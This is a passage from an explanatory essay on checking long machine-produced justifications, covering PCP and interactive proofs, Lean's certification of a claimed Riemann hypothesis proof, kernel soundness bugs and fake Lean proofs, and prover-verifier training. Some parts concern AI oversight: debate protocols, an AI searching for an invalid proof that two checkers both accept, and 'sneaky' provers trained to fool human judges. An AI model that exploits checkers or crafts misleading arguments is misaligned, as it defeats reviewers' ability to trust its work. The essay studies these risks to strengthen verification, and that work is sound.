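The comparison depends heavily on assumed numbers. If direct multiplication is half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it meets both targets and accepts correct answers 96.6 percent of the time. Nobody has tested which assumption is more accurate.

### The PCP theorem

Matrix products are a special case, but computer scientists found in the early 1990s that they could give any formal proof the same property. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) showed how a machine can rewrite a formal proof in what they called transparent form, which a second machine can check by reading a tiny, randomly chosen part. The number of steps in the check grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. They had in mind proofs too long for one person to check, such as the classification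 of finite simple groups.

The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") shows that a machine can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of its letters, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement 99 percent of the time.

The main idea is to spread every part of the proof over the whole text. Two points determine a straight line. If someone raises or lowers one of the points, the new line meets the old one only at the other point, and its height changes everywhere else. In the same way, 1,000 numbers determine a curve whose equation has degree at most 999, and two different curves of this kind agree in at most 999 places. Suppose a machine turns a proof into 1,000 numbers and writes down the height of their curve at 100,000 places. Changing one of the original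 numbers then changes at least 99,001 of those heights.

The machine also turns the rules of logic into an equation between curves. The equation holds at every point if all the steps are valid but fails at almost every point if any step is invalid, so a checker who tests a few random points will probably notice the error. Much of the difficulty in proving the theorem is in catching a prover whose numbers don't come from any such curve.

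This works only if the rules are exact enough to be written as equations. The theorem must also be encoded, like the proof, because a checker who reads only a few letters wouldn't notice a missing "not" and might accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Babai and colleagues therefore require the theorem to be in an error-correcting code, in which any two different statements differ in many places. The theorem also has to contain every definition it relies on, which makes it, in their words, "very large and ugly".

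A person could not write such an encoding or learn anything from it. The few letters that the checker reads are values of a curve and have no meaning as steps of an argument. The reviewer sees only whether a small machine accepted the proof, so she has to trust that machine and whoever translated the claim, but not the system that found the proof or the computers it ran on. Babai and colleagues wrote that one reliable PC could monitor "a herd of supercomputers" this way.

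The city with the bridge can't use this method. A machine could encode the inspection report so that any change to it would be detectable, but there is no equation that holds if and only if the report is a good reason to close the bridge.

### One prover and a human judge

In an *interactive proof*, the reviewer also asks questions, and bases them on random choices that the prover can't see. Suppose a merchant claims that two wines are different, but the reviewer can't taste any difference. Out of the merchant's sight, she tosses a coin to choose a bottle and pours a glass. She then asks him which wine it is, and repeats the test 20 times. If the wines are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of naming all 20 correctly is less than one in a million. If he names them all, she has good reason to believe him, even though she still can't taste the difference.

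Computer scientists introduced interactive proofs in 1985 and later showed that a single prover can convince a much weaker verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, the class that debate also covers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this result doesn't by itself remove the need for a second AI system. The classical results apply to computations that someone has specified exactly, but overseeing an AI system involves human judgments that nobody can write down as a formula. Unlike the classical one-prover methods, debate works even if the judge is a black box that only answers questions.

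In general, no method with only one prover can make a few checks enough when a conclusion depends on many human judgments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 judgments, and changing any one of them would reverse it. The prover can say how people would answer each question, but it might lie about one of them. To be safe, the reviewer would have to ask all 1,000 questions herself, just as she would have to check all 1,000 steps of an argument to rule out a single faulty one.

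Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgments change. The prover commits to the full list of questions and answers by sending a short checksum computed from it. The verifier, a computer program, then requests a few entries from the prover and puts those questions to people. The prover must also show, using methods related to the PCP theorem, that the conclusion follows from the list. In the most efficient version, the number of human judgments is proportional to 1/ε, regardless of how many the full computation would need. That version is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

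Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake can overturn isn't worth much. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. That makes each answer more reliable, but it may not make the conclusion robust in their sense. In one of their examples, every passage of a long legal contract must be correct. If three people judge each of 1,000 passages, changing two of the 3,000 answers, both about the same passage, could still change the verdict. A random sample would be very unlikely to include either of them.

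A procedure without a second debater still needs a special kind of argument, for much the same reason that the debate procedures in the previous section needed stable arguments. When a claim depends on every one of its steps, a reviewer still needs an exact formal check or a critic that can find the bad step.

### Does a probabilistic proof deserve acceptance?

Even where random checks work extremely well, mathematicians don't accept them as proof. The standard example is the Miller–Rabin test, which can quickly show that a number such as RSA-2048 isn't prime. To test a number n, a computer picks random numbers below n and does a short calculation with each. If n is not prime, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are *witnesses*, for which the calculation proves that n has a divisor. If n is prime, there are no witnesses. When k random picks turn up no witness, the chance of this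 happening with a number that isn't prime is at most

1/4ᵏ

For 15 picks, that is less than one in a billion. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good reason, as far as knowledge is concerned, to reject such evidence while accepting the proofs they do. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran 2009) sets out his case. Mathematicians can't reject the evidence for lacking certainty, because the classification of finite simple groups almost certainly contains invalid steps, and a computer can make the risk of error in a Miller–Rabin test as small as anyone likes. They can't reject it for being incomplete either, since they publish proofs with gaps for the reader to fill. They value understanding, but they accept proofs that provide very little of it. In a mailing-list post, *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to think that results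 confirmed in this way belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami objects that this would make knowledge too easy to get. He considers someone who claims to know that n is prime because of a Miller–Rabin test. If n is prime, no number below n is a witness, so she must also claim to know that the next random pick won't be one. This is like claiming to know, before the draw, that a lottery ticket will lose. Most philosophers deny that the ticket holder knows this, however likely she is to lose.

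Easwaran had already pointed out that the result of a primality test depends on whether the number is prime, while the odds on a lottery ticket are the same whether or not it will win. Hamami replies that this doesn't help with the next pick, because if it were going to be a witness, the person running the test would have no sign of it and would still expect a non-witness. This argument is about what counts as knowledge. A reviewer could accept it and still act on the test, just as people sensibly plan their spending on the assumption that they won't win the lottery.

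Easwaran's own answer to Fallis matters more in practice. He proposes that mathematicians want proofs to be *transferable*, meaning that the steps alone can convince an expert, without any trust in the author. A Miller–Rabin test is not transferable, because readers have to take the author's word that the numbers used in the test were chosen at random. A large number that isn't prime may have many non-witnesses, and a dishonest author could pick 100 of them to publish. If everyone agreed to use the same list of numbers, such as successive digits of π, an author could sometimes search for an n that passes even though it isn't prime.

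A reader can instead run the test again with her own random numbers. Easwaran counts this as reproducing the result, as scientists do with experiments, rather than receiving the same proof. He also concedes to Fallis that transferability gives an individual no extra reason to believe a result, though it benefits a community that wants to check its members' work. Other sciences manage without transferability, and he thinks mathematicians will have to debate whether they should too.

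How much a reviewer can learn from random checks of an AI system's work depends greatly on who draws the sample. She can rely fully on the probabilities if she draws it herself after the system has committed to its argument. If the developer tells her that 59 random checks found no errors, she also has to believe that the checks were random, that the developer reported the first 59, and that nobody repeated the exercise until it found no errors.

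## What must a person still check when a machine has checked the proof?

Random checks are a poor test of a proof because they can easily miss a single wrong step that ruins it. A proof assistant checks every step, even when the proof runs to 17 million lines. People still have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted. In the Riemann case, a mathematician can read the theorem's statement in minutes, whereas reading the proof would take years. People also need some reason to rely on the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the machine's result to be right.

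### How Lean checks a proof

To prove in Lean that 3 is odd, an author first has to define "odd", for example by declaring that n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The formal statement is then `odd 3`, and a formal proof supplies a value of k with evidence that it works. Lean calculates 2k + 1, so it accepts a proof with k = 1, which gives 3, and rejects one with k = 2, which gives 5. The example comes from a talk by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026, *Lean*).

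The same method works for general statements. To prove that the square of every odd number is odd, the author starts with an arbitrary odd number n = 2k + 1 and has to give a formula for an integer m such that n² = 2m + 1. Since n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, the formula m = 2k² + 2k works.

Authors rarely write out every inference. They type short commands called tactics, which run programs that search for the missing steps, and AI systems now often type these commands instead. The tactics produce a very detailed proof, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. Nobody has to trust the tactics or the AI system, because if either makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the proof.

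Proofs also depend on axioms, and Lean has three standard ones. The first lets authors treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third is a technical rule for treating equivalent objects as one. An author can add more axioms or type `sorry` to leave a gap, but both will appear in the list of a theorem's assumptions, which anyone can get from Lean.

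Lean's logic is a type theory, while most mathematicians learned their subject in set theory. To reassure them, Thomas Hales (2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Werner showed how to translate between set theory and a logic like Lean's, given some extra axioms about very large sets.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

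Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform where agents build on each other's proofs.

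Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so hardly anyone doubted it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise a proof of the theorem, was already 99.9 percent sure it was true. He wrote on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about the mathematics from the formal version.

It did give him practice in checking such a thing. His computer ran out of memory when he first tried to compile the code, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about it until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also looked for cheating, as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes. He had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and read those 100 or so lines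 himself. They defined a shortcut for writing proofs.

With the Riemann hypothesis, there was no accepted human proof to fall back on. If the formal proof failed, nothing else supported the claim.

### Four questions about the Riemann proof

According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof on 20 November 2026 as a 14-part archive with no comments in the code. Readers had some reason to be wary, because Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had made its stock-market debut the day before.

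The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They went through four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The questions are a guide to judging Lean code, especially when an AI system wrote it.

Buzzard asks first whether the formal statement matches the one people have in mind. Alpöge didn't write his own statement of the Riemann hypothesis. He used the one in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. Piece by piece, it reads:

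| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | for every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

Mathematicians have long known that zeta is zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is about all the other zeros.

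A careful reader will question the `n + 1`, which is there because ℕ, the natural numbers, starts at 0 in Lean. If ℕ started at 1, the list of exceptions would begin at −4, and the definition would wrongly require −2 to have real part ½. The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore gives zeta a meaningless value at 1, and the condition keeps the hypothesis from depending on it.

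The reader also has to trust `riemannZeta`, which Mathlib defines elsewhere. Mathlib contains proofs that this function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a mathematician who accepts those theorems doesn't need to work through the definition.

Maier reports another check on the statement. Combined with older formal work, the new proof yields Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality is that, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where e^γ is about 1.781. People can understand this inequality without having heard of the zeta function.

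Next, the code has to compile. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, byte for byte, in case someone had altered a definition in the library. Compiling Lean code runs any programs its author put in it, which could delete files or tamper with the results. Volunteers therefore repeated the build in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the machine, and got exactly the same proof.

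Code that compiles may still prove the wrong thing. An author could redefine a symbol so that the last line looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something trivial. To rule this out, the communities wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement is the same as the theorem in Alpöge's code.

A person must still check that the Lean code states the theorem the paper claims to prove. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and about 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count on Xena, in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. Someone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have concluded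 that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

The last question is whether the proof is valid, or whether it only passed because of a fault in Lean. Sutherland exported the proof as a file of plain data, about 62 gigabytes in size, which contains no programs that could interfere with a checker. By the evening of 20 November he had these results:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
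| leanchecker, using Lean's official kernel | each module separately | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, an independent kernel | the whole export | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, a formally verified kernel | the whole export | accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, another kernel | each module separately | accepted all, five of them only with a raised step limit |
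| Older versions of con-leche and con-ron | the whole export | no verdict, because they did not support one type definition in the proof |

The communities' statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the whole export by 21 November, but Maier describes such a run as unfinished the next morning. The discrepancy matters little because the official kernel had already accepted every module separately. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check.

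### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. Lean 4.33.1 marked it with the blue ticks that normally indicate success.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the trick relied on a mismatch between two ways of evaluating an expression. Lean can reason from a function's definition, or it can compile the function and run it, which is faster. The two methods disagreed on one low-level function that extracts part of a text. When the requested part lay extremely far beyond the end of the text, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The proof used both answers to show that an empty string equals a non-empty one. This is a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including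 Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean's kernel made no mistake in accepting the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel doesn't run compiled code, so when an author uses the command `native_decide` to bring in a result from compiled code, Lean records that result as an extra axiom. The fake proof depends on the three standard axioms and one with `native_decide` in its name. The kernel confirmed only that the theorem follows from these four axioms. It does, because the extra axiom is false and contradicts the others, and anything follows from a contradiction.

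Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with the same version of Lean, so the proof could have used the faulty function. But Lean's list of axioms for the five main theorems (the Riemann hypothesis and four generalised versions) contains only the three standard ones. If any step leading to those theorems had relied on compiled code in this way, the list would have included another axiom. The proof includes some heavy calculations, but the kernel did them itself, by the slower method.

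### Bugs in the kernel

A list of axioms won't expose a fault in the kernel, because a faulty kernel can accept a bad step without any extra axiom. This happened in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's file had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

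*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the cause. In nested inductive types, a complicated kind of definition, the kernel dropped certain arguments before checking them, so an invalid argument could get through. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later.

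More worryingly, a week-old version of nanoda had also accepted the disproof. The disproof contained an invalid expression in a place that the official kernel didn't check. Nanoda did check there, but an unrelated bug made the old version accept that kind of expression. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

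A second checker helps only if it doesn't share the first one's faults, just as a third reader of Panko's spreadsheet helped only with errors the others hadn't missed. An AI system that can read both checkers' code can also search for an invalid proof that both will accept, rather than producing one only by chance.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blames Lean's design. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for elaborate definitions, whereas Isabelle's users derive such definitions outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake there can't produce a contradiction. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and he suggests that a second checker may fail too.

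Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That answers part of Paulson's criticism, although these errors came from a deliberate search, not from a false theorem people were relying on. Paulson's objection to the amount of code in the kernel still stands, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels. His objection also applied to the Riemann proof. Maier points out that some of Alpöge's code skips the checks Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The July bug could be reached only in that way.

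The other remedy is to prove that a checker works. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that he first had Claude build a checker that justified each step in a simpler logic as it ran, but it was too slow for practical use. A later checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept.

According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), that proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts is true in a model made of sets. A contradiction isn't true in any model, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory is itself inconsistent. The proof rules out the kind of programming mistake that let the Collatz disproof through, as well as flaws in the logic con-leche implements.

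The proof about con-leche doesn't cover the compiler that turned con-leche into a working program, or the computer it ran on. To guard against a compiler fault, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A false theorem would now have to get past two programs built with different compilers. The argument is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A kernel bug could in principle have let a wrong proof through, but con-leche would accept a false theorem only if it also had a real fault that the theorem exploited.

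Claude took part at nearly every stage. It worked on the Riemann proof with Alpöge, it wrote con-leche and the proof about it under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. In February, before any of this, de Moura (2026) had warned in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* of a conflict of interest when one company supplies both the AI system and the means of verifying its work. The Riemann certification avoids the worst of this conflict because it doesn't rely on Claude's work alone. Chris Bailey wrote the checker nanoda, other people contributed checkers in several programming languages, and dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Breitner also says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

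### When the statement is wrong

All the checkers in the world won't help if the statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement.

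A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to state that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They write:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime)
```

The author meant that for every N there is a number p such that p is greater than N and both p and p + 2 are prime. But the arrow means "if … then", so the line only requires a p for which, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are prime. Choosing p = N satisfies this, because N isn't greater than itself and Lean counts an "if … then" statement as true when its condition is false. The proof takes a line or two, uses no suspicious axioms and passes every kernel. Replacing the arrow with ∧, which means "and", gives the real conjecture.

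A person who knows Lean can spot this in one line, but some statements are much longer. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Reading them at a minute per line would take about 93 hours. That is manageable, but Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the classification's exceptional cases.

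He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, a theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would only become easier to prove.

Human reviewers check what goes into Mathlib, so the communities could rely on its definition of the Riemann hypothesis. The reviewers can't keep up with what AI systems now write. According to The Next Web, Mathlib had around 3,000 proposed changes open in September and did not accept reviews by AI. Axiom's definitions are in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI that had passed 3 million lines by October. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of verified results to help readers who aren't experts in Lean. He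 lists what someone has to establish about each result, including that the formal statement means the same as the informal description.

### Verified software

Programmers can use Lean in the same way to check software. They write a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and prove that the program meets it. Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. Claude wrote a readable version, ran it through the original program's tests and then proved theorems about it. The next step, a faster version with a proof that it behaves identically, was still under way when de Moura described the project in February.

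The main theorem is that, at every compression setting, compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Claude added the size limit to make the proof easier to complete, not because compression requires it.

This is a strong result, because no amount of testing could cover every possible input. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a program that left all data unchanged would satisfy it too. The theorem also doesn't specify what the program does with a file that its own compressor didn't produce, such as one an attacker has built.

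*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test in which Claude fed malformed files to the converted program. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory faults in the verified code, which it described as among the most memory-safe it had analysed. It did find two bugs outside the verified code.

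One bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes long, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and the program could then write far more than that. Every theorem about the program assumes that the runtime works, so the proof couldn't have revealed this bug.

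Someone therefore has to decide what the specification should cover, and then read it. De Moura says that judging whether a formal specification matches what people meant "remains the human job". He suggests making this judgment easier by using a simple, slow program as the specification. In one case he wrote three lines defining an operation on a data structure, and an AI system produced 70 lines containing a faster version and a proof that the two always give the same result. To learn what the fast program does, a reviewer has to read only the three lines.

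This works when somebody can write the simple version. De Moura points out that for a medical device or a voting system, the specification also involves values, and people have to decide what counts as correct. A formal specification at least shows what they decided. He also expects AI systems to explain specifications in plain language to people who can't read Lean, but a reviewer who relies on these explanations is trusting an AI system's account of the one part that no machine has checked.

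Other people had written and vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge proved it. Software usually has no such statement, and the AI system that writes the program may also write the specification. A reviewer can then ask what useless or harmful program would also satisfy the specification. For zlib, a program that does nothing would satisfy it, so the specification needs a further requirement about the format or size of the compressed file.

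## Can a long justification be rewritten so that a person can follow it?

A machine can check a formal proof that nobody has read, but most people who rely on a theorem would still like a version they can follow. Whether they can have one depends on whether the theorem itself requires a long proof or only the particular argument is long. Ruffini filled 500 pages on the equation of the fifth degree and Abel needed six, so most of the length came from Ruffini's argument. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he also expected short arguments to follow fairly quickly, and wrote that he might have built many strange choices into his own.

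### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November 2026 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted the first rewrite of Alpöge's Lean proof, in two editions. The rewrite took five days. Rubinstein puts the readable edition at about 300,000 lines and the compact one at 76,000. The theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's, and the compact edition passed the same kinds of machine check as the original.

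Volunteers had already tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems never used. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that they could remove at most about 8 percent this way, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Nearly every line was used, yet more than 99 percent of them turned out to be dispensable. Deleting unused lines could not have revealed this, because somebody had to look for a different way to do the same work.

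The volunteers also found that the final argument makes up only 6.6 percent of Alpöge's code. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including many established theories that Lean's library lacked. If the library had contained them, the proof would have been much shorter with the same ideas. The length of a proof therefore depends partly on how much background its readers already have, just as a paper for specialists can skip what a textbook has to explain.

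The shortest version is not the easiest to read. Sernau's readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one, and its explanatory notes and reading guides bring the total to 477,000 lines. At one line a second, a person could read the 300,000 lines of code in about 83 hours, compared with 4,700 hours for the original. At a minute a line, the code would take one person two and a half working years, which is still feasible.

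Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. He starts from Alpöge's statement that his written version had passed 250,000 pages, but Alpöge has since called that statement a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bets that most of them are unnecessary. Starting from 60,000 pages, Jay's method would give about 310. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because a line of compact code may hold more mathematics than a line of the original.

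### Accounts in ordinary mathematics

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, published a 164-page guide to the proof the day after its release and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. McBurnett reports that Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote the guide at Rubinstein's direction. The guide covers only the zeta function, leaving out the generalized hypothesis, and works through the simplest case in full.

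The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates that it proves and one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so it is not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein calls the guide a working draft and lists what remains to be written up. He later added a 45-page outline of Sernau's shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which specifies the steps it assumes without proving them.

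Bartosz Naskręcki's interactive atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components, links them to the Lean code, and includes a three-sentence summary. In outline, the argument is that results from arithmetic put an upper bound on a certain sum over primes, across stretches of numbers arbitrarily far out. A zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would affect that sum in a way the bound rules out, so no such zero exists. Apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers, the zeros come in mirror pairs, so one with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. Since none of these zeros have real part above ½, none have real part below it either.

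Anyone can follow the mirror step, and a student of the subject could probably learn how a zero leaves its trace. Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the ceiling, and a short summary of that part can only name the theories involved. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to distil the proof's ideas.

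### Proofs that experts have unpacked

Experts made more progress, in less time, with an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full Riemann hypothesis says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. The weaker version says only that their real parts never exceed some fixed number below 1. OpenAI announced the proof on 6 October 2026, among 377 results. Thirteen days later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through it but were only starting to learn what it could mean.

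Those experts included Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relied on. The proof used no new concepts. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and the work was in seeing how they fitted together. The Riemann proof draws on more areas of number theory than any one specialist knows, so its readers can't rely on recognising the ideas. Thirteen days is therefore a poor guide to how long the Riemann proof will take, even in a version of a few hundred pages.

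Mathematicians also shortened a model's raw output for publication after AI disproved a conjecture in geometry. The conjecture, by Paul Erdős, had stood for 80 years when AI disproved it in May 2026, as De Toffoli and Duede mention in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. It concerned how many pairs of points, out of n points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had found that a suitable grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. A disproof of this kind is well suited to shortening because a reader doesn't need to know how the model found the better arrangements. The reader needs only the arrangements and a proof that they contain enough pairs, though that proof can still be hard.

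People can often begin to understand an AI system's output by studying a special case. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes five mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on a problem about ways to shuffle a deck of cards. AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code that they couldn't interpret at first. Then Jordan Ellenberg noticed that about five lines were enough if the number of cards was a power of two, such as 16. The group analysed those lines and found that the program was building hypercubes, cubes in higher dimensions, which nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for.

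An AI system gave Ravi Vakil's group a proof of a simpler version of their problem, which they followed line by line. In it they found a structure they had missed. They used that structure to sketch an argument for the general problem, and the AI system filled in the details. The general argument matters because understanding a special case doesn't justify the general claim. A reader who masters the simplest case in Rubinstein's guide has learned how the argument is meant to work, but not why it works in every case.

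### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to train an AI system to write checkable arguments in the first place, rather than rewriting its arguments afterwards. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2021, which they called a prover-verifier game. A strong model, the prover, tries to persuade a weaker one, the verifier, to accept an answer. The verifier is rewarded for being right, so it should learn to accept only arguments it can check, and the prover then has to supply them.

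In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so that it learned to catch the latest misleading solutions, and repeated the process.

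Kirchner's team also asked people to judge the solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, so solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. But the same training made the sneaky prover better at fooling people, who judged its solutions less accurately. When the team trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to judge.

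Training for checkable solutions raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a loss that the researchers called a "legibility tax". The size of that loss is now mostly of historical interest, since current models find such problems easy. The experiment also left open whether the method works for long solutions or unsolved problems, because its solutions were a few lines long and the researchers knew the right answers. Without a proof assistant, nobody can label attempts at an unsolved problem as right or wrong in advance.

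*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model only to solve problems, then training a second to translate its solutions into a checkable form without changing the answers. The solver then doesn't have to trade accuracy for clarity. People and Claude handled the Riemann proof in roughly the same way, producing a sprawling argument first and rewriting it afterwards. However, the translated solution can reach the same answer by different reasoning from the original.

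### Does the readable version match the original?

A readable version of a long justification is a new argument. Suppose a reviewer has a long proof that a machine has checked and a 70-page account that she has read and understood. The machine's check supports the theorem but not the account, as with the Navier–Stokes result, whose written and formal proofs did not correspond. If the account replaces a difficult step with an easier but false one, its conclusion is still true, so she can't detect the error from the conclusion.

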